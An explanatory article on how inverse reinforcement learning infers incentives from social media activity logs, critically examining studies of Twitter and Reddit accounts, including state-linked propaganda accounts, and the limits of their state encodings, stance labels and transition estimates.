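# Inverse reinforcement learning on social media activity, and what it reveals about strategy

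## What does inverse reinforcement learning look for in a record of online activity?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer incentives from behaviour. A researcher supplies a record of what someone did at each step and a description of the situation at the time. The method then computes a set of numbers, called the reward, under which those actions would have been sensible. Roboticists use it to get machines to copy skilled operators, and it also interests researchers who study animal behaviour. Since 2014 researchers have also applied it to social media, where posts, replies and reshares leave a time-stamped log.

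An account that posts about an election forty times a day might belong to a hobbyist, a campaign worker or a government employee, and none of them has to say which. Observers can see the account's actions but not the incentives behind them. If researchers could recover those incentives from the log of actions and reactions, they could better answer questions about propaganda and covert influence, as well as ordinary posting habits. Papers in this area often call the result an account's "strategy", but that word has several meanings, and the method supports some of them better than others.

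### The forward problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward. An agent (a robot, a program or, in a model, a person) acts, sees what follows, collects some reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more over time. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey of computational work on echo chambers, describes a social media user in these terms. At each step the user reads messages from neighbours in the network and picks from a short list: ignore, reshare, reply, click, compose. The reward for the choice is

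$$r = \alpha E + \beta S - \eta C$$

where $E$ is the engagement the message gets, $S$ is how well it matches the user's own preferences, and $C$ is the effort or risk of acting. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ set how much each of these matters, so a user who craves attention has a large $\alpha$. The survey also allows an extra term for changes in the neighbours' engagement or opinions, which would suit a user who wants to persuade people more than to be popular with them.

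A smaller, invented example is easier to work out by hand. An account is always in one of two *states*, depending on whether someone has just reshared it. In either state it can take one of two *actions*, posting or keeping quiet. Its *trajectory* is the sequence of state and action pairs in time order. Its *reward* is 1 at every step that follows a reshare and 0 at other steps, minus 0.2 whenever it posts, because posting takes effort.

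The *transition probabilities* describe how what others do next depends partly on what the account does. For example, the chance of a reshare at the next step might be 0.1 if the account doesn't post, since someone may stumble on an old post. Posting straight after a reshare, while people are looking, raises the chance to 0.6, but posting when nobody has engaged raises it only to 0.2. The last ingredient is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At 0.9, a reshare one step away counts for 0.9 and a reshare two steps away for 0.81.

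The forward problem is to find the best *policy*, meaning the probability of each action in each state. After a reshare, posting adds 0.5 to the chance of another one. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is more than the 0.2 penalty for posting, so the account should post. When nobody has engaged, posting adds only 0.1 to the chance. That is worth 0.09 at the next step, or about 0.13 once later reshares are counted, so the account should not post. If the discount factor were 0.3, posting after a reshare would be worth only 0.15, and the best policy would be never to post.

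Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, set out the same ingredients for Reddit in the standard notation. A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. Add a reward $r$, which may attach to a state or to an action in a state, and the agent's problem is to find the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ that makes the expected discounted total as large as possible:

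$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

### The inverse problem

An observer who doesn't know the account's reward can still see from its log that it posts after reshares and otherwise stays quiet. The observer can also use the log to estimate how others tend to react. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the account's behavior the best choice, given those reactions.

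*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". It covers the case in which the observer knows the whole policy and the more realistic case in which the observer has only a finite set of trajectories, as with any social media log. From early on, the method faced the problems that many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour and that people seldom behave optimally. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the estimator that most social media studies use, relaxes the optimality requirement by assuming only that actions with higher long-run value are exponentially more likely.

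Ng and Russell gave two reasons for wanting the reward. One is imitation, or "apprenticeship learning", in which a machine acquires a skill by watching someone who has it. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give the usual reason for computing a reward instead of copying the actions directly, which is that the reward is the "most succinct and transferable definition of the task". The invented account shows what "transferable" means. Suppose the platform changes its feed so that posting when nobody has engaged now raises the chance of a reshare to 0.5. A copy of the old policy would still keep quiet in that state, but someone who knew the reward could redo the calculation and correctly predict that the account will start posting there.

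The other reason to use inverse reinforcement learning is to find out what a natural system is optimising. The McGill slides mention foraging bees and the vocalisations of songbirds. Explaining behaviour is more demanding than imitating it because it requires finding the reward the agent actually had, while any reward that produces the right behaviour is enough for imitation, at least while the surroundings stay the same.

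Most research on social media has aimed to explain behaviour, sometimes for the purpose of detection or prediction. Das and Lavoie (2014), in *The Effects of Feedback on Human Behavior in Social Media*, asked how replies change which Reddit communities people put their effort into. *Learning to Optimize via Wasserstein Deep Inverse Optimal Control* (2018) addressed the problem of predicting which Twitter user would post at a given moment. In *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2019), Hoiles and colleagues asked whether groups of YouTube users comment as if they were maximising a utility when getting information takes effort. Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara (2020), in *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether Twitter accounts tied to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that interfered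 in the online debate around the 2016 US election, respond to different incentives from other users. Geissler and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Analyzing the Strategy of Propaganda using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how accounts spreading pro-Russian messages on Twitter in 2022 dealt with supporters and opponents. The two most recent studies use Reddit. Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu (2025), in *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether people in unrelated communities behave alike. Schneider and colleagues asked whether an account's behaviour alone is enough to identify it as state-linked, meaning that a platform or government has attributed it to a state's influence operation.

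### What the order of events adds

These studies keep events in sequence, whereas a simpler analysis would only count posts and replies. The exception is the YouTube study, which models commenting as a set of one-off choices. Two more invented accounts, each observed for 100 steps, show what information is lost by only counting.

| | Posts after a reshare | Quiet after a reshare | Posts after no reaction | Quiet after no reaction |
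|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Account B | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

Accounts A and B each post 50 times, and each has 50 steps that follow a reshare, so their totals are the same. But A posts at 80% of the steps that follow a reshare, and B at 20%. A tends to post when it has just received attention, while B posts mostly when it hasn't.

Das and Lavoie found a real pattern of this kind on Reddit. They compared the share of a user's time that went to a community before a given comment with the share that went to it afterwards. The more replies the comment drew, the more the share tended to grow. Totals for the whole period would blur this, because they mix what the user did before the replies with what the user did after them. (The comparison does not settle what caused what. A user who was warming to a community anyway might both write better comments there and stay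 longer.)

The order of an account's own actions may not be enough, though. Luceri and colleagues first grouped 2,323 Twitter accounts by their sequences of tweets, retweets, replies and mentions. Trolls, their word for the state-linked accounts, were about 15% of the sample. They made up between 13.8% and 17.1% of each of four clusters and 5% of the fifth, whose members replied more than most. Luceri and colleagues concluded that trolls were indistinguishable from other users on that evidence, and moved to a model that includes the feedback an account receives. That conclusion reads a little too much into the result, because clustering separates accounts by the main differences among them and can easily miss the one difference a researcher cares about. Still, the result was a fair reason to try adding other people's reactions to the sequence.

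Geissler and Feuerriegel make the general argument for sequential models: descriptive analyses are static, so they cannot capture the complex dependencies in how users behave. This is right about totals. It is less clearly right about description as such, because the table above is a description, and anyone can produce it by counting. Divide each count by the total for its state and the result is the *empirical policy*:

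$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} N(s,a')}$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the account took action $a$ in state $s$. The formula contains no reward, so the reasons for keeping events in order don't by themselves justify inferring one. With the right reward, we could also explain why account A follows up on attention and predict what A would do if attention became harder to get.

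### Four meanings of "strategy"

Geissler and Feuerriegel write that the reward structure "encodes the strategy" by which a user spreads propaganda. Later they conclude that human users "strategically elicit resharing behavior of others", and say their approach sheds light on "coordination tactics". These are three different claims, and evidence for one may not bear on the others. Das and Lavoie use "strategy" in yet another sense, from game theory, where a pure strategy is the choice of a community to post in and a mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over communities.

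In its weakest sense, a strategy is an account's tendency to respond to a given situation in a particular way. This tendency is a policy, and if the log is long enough, an observer can find it by counting how often the account takes each action in each situation.

People also use "strategy" to mean a goal, such as getting attention or driving opponents out of a conversation. In the model, the reward corresponds to this goal.

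In a stricter sense, a strategy is a plan that relies on expected reactions. The attention-seeking user in the first example posts now because they expect reshares to follow, and would stop if they expected otherwise. Having a goal is not enough. Someone who enjoys arguing gets what they want from writing each reply, whatever anybody does next. In the model, that person's reward comes from the act of replying, so they would behave the same way even if the discount factor were zero. For the attention-seeking user, posting itself has a negative reward, and the only positive reward comes from later reshares.

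Several accounts can also share a plan, with one posting, for example, and the rest standing by to reshare. Most people mean this kind of group plan when they talk about a coordinated campaign. Luceri and colleagues, Geissler and Feuerriegel, and both of the recent Reddit studies model each account separately, so an account's partners enter the model only as part of its surroundings, as a source of reshares and replies like any other. Schneider and colleagues note that methods for finding coordinated groups depend on links between accounts, such as synchronised activity or shared web addresses, whereas theirs classifies each account from its own public trajectory.

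An account can follow a policy without having goals, expectations or partners. For example, a script someone wrote years ago and forgot might post a thank-you whenever another user reshares the account, and otherwise post nothing. This is also the best policy for the attention-seeking account. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer a reward from the script's log even though the script has no goal. Hoiles and colleagues point out that classical versions of the method assume a suitable reward exists, whereas their own approach checks whether any utility function could account for the data. That check can detect behaviour that no utility function explains, but it can't detect cases like the script, where a utility function fits the behaviour by accident.

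The goal may belong to whoever wrote the script, but the log does not show whether that person wanted more reshares, wanted to be polite or was trying out some software. The script and the attention-seeker would behave differently only if other people's reactions changed. If the thank-yous began to put people off, the attention-seeker would learn to stop posting them, while the script would continue.

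## How is an account's activity turned into states and actions?

A social media log records events, such as a post at 09:00 and a reshare of it at 09:01, but it contains no states. Before researchers can infer a reward, they have to write a short list of states, a short list of actions, and rules for turning each event into one or the other. These lists and rules make up an *encoding*. Most work in this area uses one of three encodings, and the choice partly determines what a study can find.

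### Three encodings

For Twitter, Luceri and colleagues treat what an account does as its actions and what other people do to it as its states. That gives four actions and three states, or 12 state-action pairs. Geissler and Feuerriegel keep the same actions but split the replies an account receives into supporting and opposing ones, which makes 16 pairs.

Reddit needed a different design because its discussions branch. A user starts a thread in a topical community (a "subreddit"), other people comment directly on the opening post ("root comments"), and further replies appear beneath those comments. Yuan and colleagues defined 12 states and six actions for this structure, and Schneider and colleagues later reused them to look for government-linked accounts.

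| | States | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 3 × 4 | reshared; replied to or mentioned; no response | tweet; reshare; reply or mention; nothing |
| Twitter, 4 × 4 | reshared; supporting reply; opposing reply; no response | tweet; reshare; reply or mention; nothing |
| Reddit, 12 × 6 | first move: opened a thread, root comment, or reply that agrees, is neutral or disagrees (5 states); later move: root comment, or reply of the same three kinds (4 states); received a reply of the same three kinds (3 states) | wait for a reply; open a thread; root comment; reply that agrees, is neutral or disagrees |

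Every Twitter state describes only how other people responded, whereas nine of the 12 Reddit states record the user's own latest move. The other three, the "received a reply" states, record what someone else did. A Reddit policy can therefore show that a user tends to follow one disagreeing reply with another when nobody has answered, which the Twitter encodings can't show. However, a high reward for most Reddit states concerns the user's own habits, while a high reward for a Twitter state concerns other people's attention.

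### One log, converted by hand

Take an invented Twitter account with eight events in its log:

1. Monday, 09:00: the account posts a tweet.
2. 09:01: someone reshares it.
3. 09:02: the account posts a second tweet.
4. 09:05: the account reshares a stranger's tweet.
5. 09:30: someone replies in support.
6. 09:31: someone else replies in opposition.
7. The following Monday, 09:31: the account posts a reply that disagrees with someone.
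8. 09:40: someone reshares the second tweet, and the log ends.

When the account first posts, nobody has responded yet, so the first pair is (no response, tweet). The reshare at 09:01 puts the account in the "reshared" state, so its next tweet gives the pair (reshared, tweet). Nobody responds again before 09:05, so event 4 becomes (no response, reshare).

Events 5 and 6 are both replies from other people, with no action by the account in between. Every state needs an action, so the rules record "nothing" as the action after the first reply. The account's reply a week later becomes the action for event 6, the opposing reply. Geissler and Feuerriegel illustrate their model with almost the same case, a supporting reply followed by an opposing one. The last reshare also gets "nothing" if the researcher keeps it, although the account might have reacted the next day.

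On Reddit, a similar user might open two threads, comment on a stranger's post, get one reply that agrees and one that disagrees, and answer the one that disagrees. The Reddit encoding has no equivalent of the two reshares by other people. Yuan and colleagues define the initial states as a user's "first or only interaction". This presumably means the first in a given discussion, since there is no separate state for someone who opens a second thread.

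| Step | Twitter, 3 × 4 | Twitter, 4 × 4 | Reddit, 12 × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no response, tweet | no response, tweet | opened a thread, open a thread |
| 2 | reshared, tweet | reshared, tweet | opened a thread, root comment |
| 3 | no response, reshare | no response, reshare | first root comment, wait |
| 4 | replied to, nothing | supporting reply, nothing | received agreement, wait |
| 5 | replied to, reply | opposing reply, reply | received disagreement, disagreeing reply |
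| 6 | reshared, nothing | reshared, nothing | |

The pairs record only the order of events. In step 5, the Twitter pair is the same whether the account was answering its opponent or had ignored both replies and started an argument with a third person. In step 6, the reshare is of a tweet from the week before, but it comes directly after the account's reply, as if the reply had caused it.

### Steps count events, not time

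The account took one minute to tweet after the first reshare and a week to reply after the opposing message, but each gap falls within a single step. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their Reddit model is indexed by events and does not explicitly represent duration. This can hide differences between accounts. In their data, state-linked accounts posted again within a minute 25.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% for ordinary users, and went silent for more than 72 hours 4.4% of the time, compared with 1.3%.

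Measuring time in events also changes what the discount factor means. Both Yuan and colleagues and Geissler and Feuerriegel set it to 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. Because ten steps might take a busy account ten minutes and a quiet one a year, the discount factor can't measure patience in the everyday sense.

An event-based log also cannot contain the pair (no response, nothing), because a step exists only if the account or somebody else did something. Luceri and colleagues list 12 pairs but never observed this one. *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs* (Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues, 2022) reuses the encoding with a different kind of classifier and counts only 11 pairs, since the twelfth describes no observable activity.

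As a result, every account in the "no response" state appears to act 100% of the time. Someone who tweets once, gets no reaction and gives up for a month looks no more discouraged than someone who tweets again a minute later. The invented accounts A and B, which sometimes stayed quiet after getting no reaction, could not appear in this kind of data. Geissler and Feuerriegel describe their time steps as "measured in seconds", but they order the trajectory by event and insert "nothing" by a similar rule. If each second were a step, there would be 86,400 steps a day, and (no response, nothing) would be by far the most common pair.

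The rule for inserting "nothing" can also make a popular account look unresponsive. Suppose two accounts each post one tweet every morning, whatever happened the day before. One gets a single reshare a day, so a tweet follows 100% of its reshares. The other gets 200 reshares a day. The first 199 are each paired with "nothing" and only the last with a tweet, so a tweet follows just 0.5% of its reshares. The two accounts behave identically, but the policies estimated from their logs are almost opposite. When two groups of accounts differ in how often they post after a reshare, a researcher would want to know how many reshares each group receives before concluding anything about incentives.

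Researchers could instead divide time into fixed steps. *Learning to Optimize via Wasserstein Deep Inverse Optimal Control* models a Twitter user as deciding at each step whether to post, so not posting counts as an action. The drawback is that researchers have to choose the length of a step. With one-minute steps, an account that posts ten times a day does nothing in more than 99% of them. Schneider and colleagues suggest semi-Markov models, which represent how long an account stays in a state before the next event. A simpler fix is to insert a symbol between two actions to show whether minutes, hours, days or weeks passed, as is done in BLOC, a method they tested for comparison.

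### Stance labels

The log also doesn't record whether a reply supports or opposes an account. A text classifier has to label the reply, and that label becomes the state.

For the propaganda study, three crowdworkers read each of 1,250 replies and mentions and voted on whether it supported the message it answered, with neutral replies counted as opposing. Geissler and Feuerriegel trained BERTweet, a language model built for tweets, on these labels and used the model to score the remaining replies, counting any score above 0.5 as support.

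Crowdworkers labelled 40.66% of replies as supporting, but the classifier labelled only 25.55% that way. The two figures cover different replies, so some of the gap may be real. But if the hand-labelled sample was representative, the classifier must have missed at least 37% of the supporting replies, and at least a fifth of the replies it labelled as opposing were supporting.

Errors like these distort the estimated policy. Suppose an account answers 60% of opposing replies and 20% of supporting ones. If a fifth of the "opposing" replies are really supportive, the account appears to answer only 52% of them, and the difference between the two states shrinks from 40 percentage points to 32. A longer log would not help, because the same mistakes would continue at the same rate.

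Some classifier errors could create a difference instead of shrinking one. All three supportive replies that Geissler and Feuerriegel give as examples contain a pro-Russian hashtag, and none of the opposing examples does. If the classifier relies on hashtags, and some automated accounts are programmed to react to hashtags, those accounts will seem to respond to support. Geissler and Feuerriegel report that their main findings held when they used stricter cut-offs, 0.7 for support and 0.3 for opposition. Stricter cut-offs address borderline replies, but not replies that the classifier confidently mislabels.

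The Reddit encoding depends even more heavily on labels. Yuan and colleagues trained DeBERTaV3, a general-purpose language model, to classify replies as agreement, neutrality or disagreement. It classified 68.3% of test examples correctly, the best result of the three models they tried. These labels determine nine of the 12 states and three of the six actions. Mislabeling a user's own reply makes two consecutive state-action pairs wrong, because the reply is the action in the first pair and the state in the second.

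Yuan and colleagues identify a group of "Disagreers", who post disagreeing replies especially in response to disagreement. That description depends on pairs such as (received disagreement, disagreeing reply), in which both labels must be correct. If errors were independent and equally common for every kind of reply, both would be right only 47% of the time. The classifier was also trained on five political subreddits, including r/Brexit and r/Republican, and then used to label conversations about football, Minecraft and memes. Its accuracy there may well be lower, because friendly mockery between football fans doesn't look much like a political argument.

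### What the log leaves out

None of the three encodings records what anybody read. When an account does "nothing" after a reply, its owner may have decided to ignore the reply, or may have been asleep. The same problem affects other people's responses. The chance that a given person responds to a post is

$$P(\text{response}) = P(\text{seen}) \times P(\text{response} \mid \text{seen})$$

and the log gives evidence only about the product. If 20% of followers see a post and 5% of those respond, 1% respond overall. If 2% see it and half of them respond, the result is also 1%. In the first case the audience is large and bored, and in the second it is small and enthusiastic.

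The platform's ranking system strongly influences who sees which posts. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared posts with identical text on custom feeds at Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. In 33% of the matched sets, the feed returned one copy and left out another, and in 6.8%, one copy reached the top ten while another was missing. Copies tended to do better if the same feed had shown the author's earlier posts. An account in the "no response" state may therefore have written a dull post, or the feed may never have shown the post to anyone. Past exposure also affects present exposure, which fits badly with a model in which only the current state and action matter.

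*Learning to Optimize via Wasserstein Deep Inverse Optimal Control* tried to fill part of this gap. For a Twitter dataset of 280,000 users and 550,000 tweets and retweets, it reconstructed each user's timeline by collecting all the tweets from the people they followed. It reported that friends' behaviour influenced 90% of the users in deciding when to post. The dataset has only about two events per user, which is little evidence for a finding about individuals. The reconstructed timelines also contain tweets that users could have seen but may not have read. Someone who posts just after a friend may have read the friend's tweet, or both may have been watching the same football match.

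A timeline rebuilt from the accounts a user follows also differs from the one Twitter showed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that Twitter's engagement-ranked feed, unlike the chronological feed, includes accounts the user doesn't follow. People are less likely to see tweets further down the timeline, so *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) gives each tweet a weight that falls from 1 towards 0 as it moves down.

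The direct solution is to record people's screens. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, did roughly this with a browser extension that logged more than 800,000 tweets loaded on the screens of 243 consenting users. Each participant also spent a week on each of the two timelines, and the researchers found less news on the algorithmic one. But this method needs consent, so it won't work for covert propaganda accounts.

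Researchers can also model exposure, meaning which posts each user saw. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, studied how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets. They estimated how many posts each user saw from the user's past retweets, then divided those views among the outlets and politicians according to how often each one posted and what similar users had shared. A separate part of the model estimates the chance that a user retweets a post after seeing it. The model predicted the next month's retweets better than repeating the previous month's did, in every month except March 2020, when the pandemic reached Italy. This is some evidence that the approach is useful, but the views are still estimated from retweets. If the assumed link between viewing and retweeting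 is wrong, users who saw few posts will wrongly appear uninterested.

Yuan and colleagues also left out Reddit's upvotes and downvotes because the public data don't reliably show when people cast them. They suggest that this may introduce "a minor bias", but the bias could easily be larger, because votes decide which comments Reddit displays prominently and which it hides, and for many comments they may be the only feedback the writer gets. In this encoding, a user whose comment gets 500 upvotes and no replies looks the same as one whose comment everyone ignored. The two Twitter encodings also leave out likes.

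Schneider and colleagues point out that datasets usually lack private messages and activity in non-public groups. People running an influence operation may use these channels to agree on who will post and who will reshare. Deletions remove further evidence. Luceri and colleagues could study the Russian accounts only because other researchers had used a paid data service to obtain the accounts' tweets, including those deleted after Twitter suspended the accounts. When Schneider and colleagues retrieved their Reddit data, 797 of the 944 accounts that Reddit had named as suspicious showed no activity.

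### Who has enough activity to study

A model can learn little from an account with only a few events, so researchers set a minimum. Luceri and colleagues required at least ten posts by the account and at least ten occasions when it was involved in other people's posts. This left 342 of 1,148 Russian trolls (30%) but only 1,981 of 1,166,760 other users (0.17%). The remaining ordinary users can hardly be typical of people who tweeted about the election, though the remaining trolls may be fairly typical of trolls.

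Luceri and colleagues found that their classifier improved as they raised the minimum activity required to include an account. They credit the extra information about each account, which is probably part of the reason. But raising the minimum also removes less active accounts from the sample, and trolls may be easier to tell apart from other users when both are very active.

Geissler and Feuerriegel used a lower minimum, five messages and five responses. Like the higher one, it excludes accounts that posted a lot but got almost no response, so a finding that propagandists rely on reshares would apply only to propagandists who got some response. Schneider and colleagues instead required ten interactions in total, counting both the account's own and others' responses to it, which reduced 147 active suspicious accounts to 99. A combined minimum can create a false pattern. An account that rarely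 posts can pass only if it gets many responses, so among the accounts that barely qualify, those that post less will get more responses, even if the two are unrelated in general.

Yuan and colleagues deliberately included less active users. For each subreddit and year, they took the 50 most active users and then 50 at random from each quarter of the activity ranking. The top 50 still make up a fifth of this initial pool, regardless of the subreddit's size. They also removed deleted and banned accounts, which excluded some of the people whose behaviour was most extreme.

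Minimum-activity rules are a particular problem for research on feedback, because some people stop posting when nobody responds. A user who leaves Twitter after eight tweets with no reaction has clearly responded to being ignored, but is excluded for not reaching the minimum of ten. Because the sample overrepresents people who kept posting, a study of it will tend to underestimate how much being ignored discourages people.

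## How does the model represent other people's reactions?

When each account is modelled separately, everybody else is part of the environment. Luceri and colleagues describe Twitter as many accounts interacting to reach goals such as spreading content or becoming popular, but in each of their models only one account has goals. Geissler and Feuerriegel call other people's behaviour "exogenous", meaning it comes from outside the model. Yuan and colleagues treat all of Reddit except the user as the environment, so two users can affect each other only through that environment.

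These models include other people's past reactions in the state and represent the reactions an account can expect through the transition probabilities. If an account keeps posting and its posts usually bring reshares, a wish for reshares could explain the posting. If its posts rarely bring reshares, the account probably gets something else out of posting. An error in the transition probabilities therefore leads to an error in the inferred reward.

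### Counting reactions

Luceri and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities from the account's own history. They count triples, each made up of a state, the action that followed it and the next state:

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s''} N(s,a,s'')}$$

The invented Twitter account's eight logged events produced six state-action pairs under the encoding that separates supporting from opposing replies. These six consecutive pairs give five triples.

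| State | Action | Next state | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no response | tweet | reshared | 1 |
| reshared | tweet | no response | 1 |
| no response | reshare | supporting reply | 1 |
| supporting reply | nothing | opposing reply | 1 |
| opposing reply | reply | reshared | 1 |

Each pair occurs once with a known outcome, so that outcome gets an estimated probability of 1. According to this table, tweeting when nobody is responding always gets the account a reshare, and staying quiet after praise always attracts criticism.

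A longer log would help, but the full table has 64 entries, one for each combination of the 16 pairs and four possible next states. The four probabilities for each pair must add up to 1, so 48 of them have to be estimated. The shortest histories that Geissler and Feuerriegel accept have five messages and five responses. These make five to ten pairs, depending on how many responses go unanswered, and so four to nine triples. At least 55 of the 64 entries are then zero, and at least seven of the 16 pairs have no recorded outcome. The average user in their sample posted 36 messages and received 12 retweets, which is more data but still not much. Luceri and colleagues have only 36 entries to fill and require at least 20 events. The Reddit data are much more extensive, with 5.9 million interactions for 662 users, or about 8,900 each.

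When the model has only a few posts to learn from, luck can lead it to infer different motives for two people who have the same ones. Suppose an account posts five times when nobody has engaged, and the true chance of a reshare is 0.2 each time. There is a 33% chance that it gets no reshares. The model then has to explain five posts that apparently had no prospect of attention, and it will tend to do so with a reward for posting itself. There is also a 26% chance of two or more reshares, in which case a wish for reshares may be enough to explain the posts. Averaging over hundreds of accounts will cancel some of this noise, but not any error the accounts share.

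One such error could come from the empty rows. Inferring a reward means comparing what the account did with what it could have done, so the calculation needs transition probabilities even for actions the account never took. An account that tweets after every reshare leaves no record of what would have followed if it had kept quiet. When an account behaves more consistently, we know more about its policy but less about the alternatives. Researchers who fill the empty rows with equal probabilities imply that the account thought every reaction equally likely, while those who use zeros imply that nothing worth having would follow. Neither of the Twitter papers explains how it fills these rows.

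Researchers could instead pool the triples from all accounts, but then the model would treat a celebrity and someone with 12 followers as expecting the same response to a tweet. Statisticians often compromise by starting from the pooled estimate and moving towards the account's own counts as they accumulate.

The table uses the account's entire history, so even with perfect counts, the model would explain the first post by reactions the account received months later. This may be roughly right for a professional who has run similar accounts before. A newcomer has to learn how people react, and some of their early posts may be attempts to find out.

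### Which post gets the credit?

A triple records what happened next, regardless of what caused it. The last row of the table therefore counts the reshare of a week-old tweet as a result of the account's reply. Geissler and Feuerriegel's illustration, in which a supporting reply is followed by an opposing one, has the same problem. Even if both people were answering the user's tweet, the model treats the second reply as what happened after the user did "nothing".

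Popular posts make this worse, because "nothing" gets the credit for most of their reshares. If the account writes three dull replies to strangers while the reshares are coming in, each reply will also seem to have earned a reshare.

Posting quickly can make tweets look less effective than they are. Someone who publishes a thread of ten tweets in one go will usually get no reaction until it is finished, so the model treats the first nine as getting no response and credits the tenth with the whole reaction. State-linked accounts on Reddit were about twice as likely as ordinary users to post again within a minute. If the same is true on Twitter, their tweets will look less effective than other people's, and the model may estimate that they care less about reactions.

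An outside event can also make an account look influential. Suppose a model has daily steps and big news breaks on one day in five. An account posts on 80% of news days and 20% of other days. Someone reshares one of its old or new posts on 50% of news days and 10% of other days, whether or not it posts that day. Posting doesn't change the chance of a reshare on either kind of day, yet reshares occur on 30% of the days the account posts and only 12% of the days it doesn't. Similarly, a feed that favours authors it has shown before, as in the Bluesky experiment, could produce a run of reshares almost regardless of what the author did next.

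Some of these errors are avoidable. Reddit's data show which comment each reply answers, and Yuan and colleagues use those links to collect direct replies to each user's posts. But their "received a reply" states cover a reply to any of the user's comments, so the model doesn't record which comment was answered. To keep the link, the state would have to list every post that might still get a response, which would make the number of states enormous. Keeping the link also wouldn't help with news or ranking.

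A model that mistakes what caused a reaction can still describe a user correctly if the user makes the same mistake, because a reward should explain what the user was trying to do, and that depends on what they expected. For example, a user may wrongly believe that their latest reply brought in reshares that were due to news or ranking, whose effects are hard for users to see. This is less plausible when the reshares are of old posts, because Twitter notifies users which tweet was reshared. In such cases the model treats the user as confused when they probably aren't. Measuring real effects takes more than a log, such as an experiment that changes the feedback people receive.

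### An audience that doesn't adapt

These models use one set of transition probabilities for an account's whole history. Suppose account B reshares 80% of account A's tweets until Twitter suspends B halfway through the period, after which nobody reshares A. Counting gives a 40% chance of a reshare, which was never true. If A then gives up, the model assumes A faced the same 40% chance both while it was posting and after it stopped, when in fact A reacted sensibly to losing its audience.

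People also adapt to the account. Followers who enjoy one tweet a day may mute someone who sends 30. A table of counts from when the account tweeted once a day will predict that 30 tweets bring 30 times the chances of a reshare. This makes an inferred reward less useful for predicting what an account would do in new circumstances, because the prediction also depends on how people would react to the new behaviour, and the log contains only their reactions to past behaviour.

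### One plan, two separate models

Suppose A and B work for the same campaign. A writes tweets and B reshares them within minutes to get a hashtag into Twitter's trending topics. In A's model, tweets usually bring reshares, and the inferred reward suggests that A wants them. In B's model, B reshares other people's tweets although nobody reacts to B, so the inferred reward suggests that B likes resharing. The analysis would therefore describe A as an attention-seeker and B as a fan. A real attention-seeker and a real fan could leave the same two logs and would get the same two rewards. Neither model represents the hashtag, and A's states don't even record that B did the resharing.

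Similar rewards also don't show that accounts are working together, since thousands of unconnected people may all want reshares. Geissler and Feuerriegel argue, citing the theory of collective action, that bots and humans in their data are probably coordinating because they have a common goal. But the common goal is a premise of that argument, and people can share a goal without knowing of each other. They also suggest that the bots' response to supporting replies may point to a network of bots that support one another. This is possible, but the model's states don't record whether a supporting reply came from a bot or a person.

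A model of coordination needs to cover several accounts at once. *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (2020) does this without rewards. It jointly fits a model of when each event happens, given the events before it, and a model that sorts accounts into hidden groups. This approach can detect that account B is regularly active just after account A, information that separate reward models discard. It can't show why B follows A, and it might also group football fans who all post after a goal. Even so, the identity of the accounts and the timing of their activity are more direct evidence of who acts together than their separate rewards.

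### A crowd of interchangeable users

Modelling people individually soon becomes impossible as their number grows. If 406 people each post about one of 15 topics, there are 15 to the power of 406 possible combinations. A *mean field game* avoids this by treating people as interchangeable and tracking only the share of them in each situation. Each person responds to these shares, and their combined responses produce the next shares.

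Yang, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior*, applied this idea to Twitter's trending topics. What people post about affects which topics trend, and the list of trending topics affects what people post about next. In their model, the population state $\pi^n$ is the share of users on each topic in hour $n$, and the action $P^n$ is a table of the probabilities of moving from one topic to another. The dynamics are simple bookkeeping:

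$$\pi_j^{n+1} = \sum_i \pi_i^n P_{ij}^n$$

If 70% of users are on topic 1 and 30% on topic 2, and if 10% of the first group and 40% of the second switch, then topic 1 will have 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% of users an hour later. The reward for the population averages the rewards $r_{ij}$ of the individual moves:

$$R(\pi^n,P^n) = \sum_i \pi_i^n \sum_j P_{ij}^n\, r_{ij}(\pi^n,P_i^n)$$

Because $r_{ij}$ depends on $\pi^n$, the reward for joining a topic can increase or decrease with the number of people already there. Yang and colleagues proved that a version of this game is equivalent to an ordinary Markov decision process with the population as the agent, which let them infer the reward using a form of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

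The data came from 406 Twitter users in Atlanta who followed prominent local accounts, such as the Atlanta Falcons football team, and had responded to at least two trending topics within four days. On each of 27 days, the researchers recorded the top 14 trending topics at 9am, then counted every hour until midnight how many of these users posted about each. A fifteenth "null" topic covered users who posted about none of them. They fitted the model to 21 days and predicted the other six from the share of users on each topic at the start of each day.

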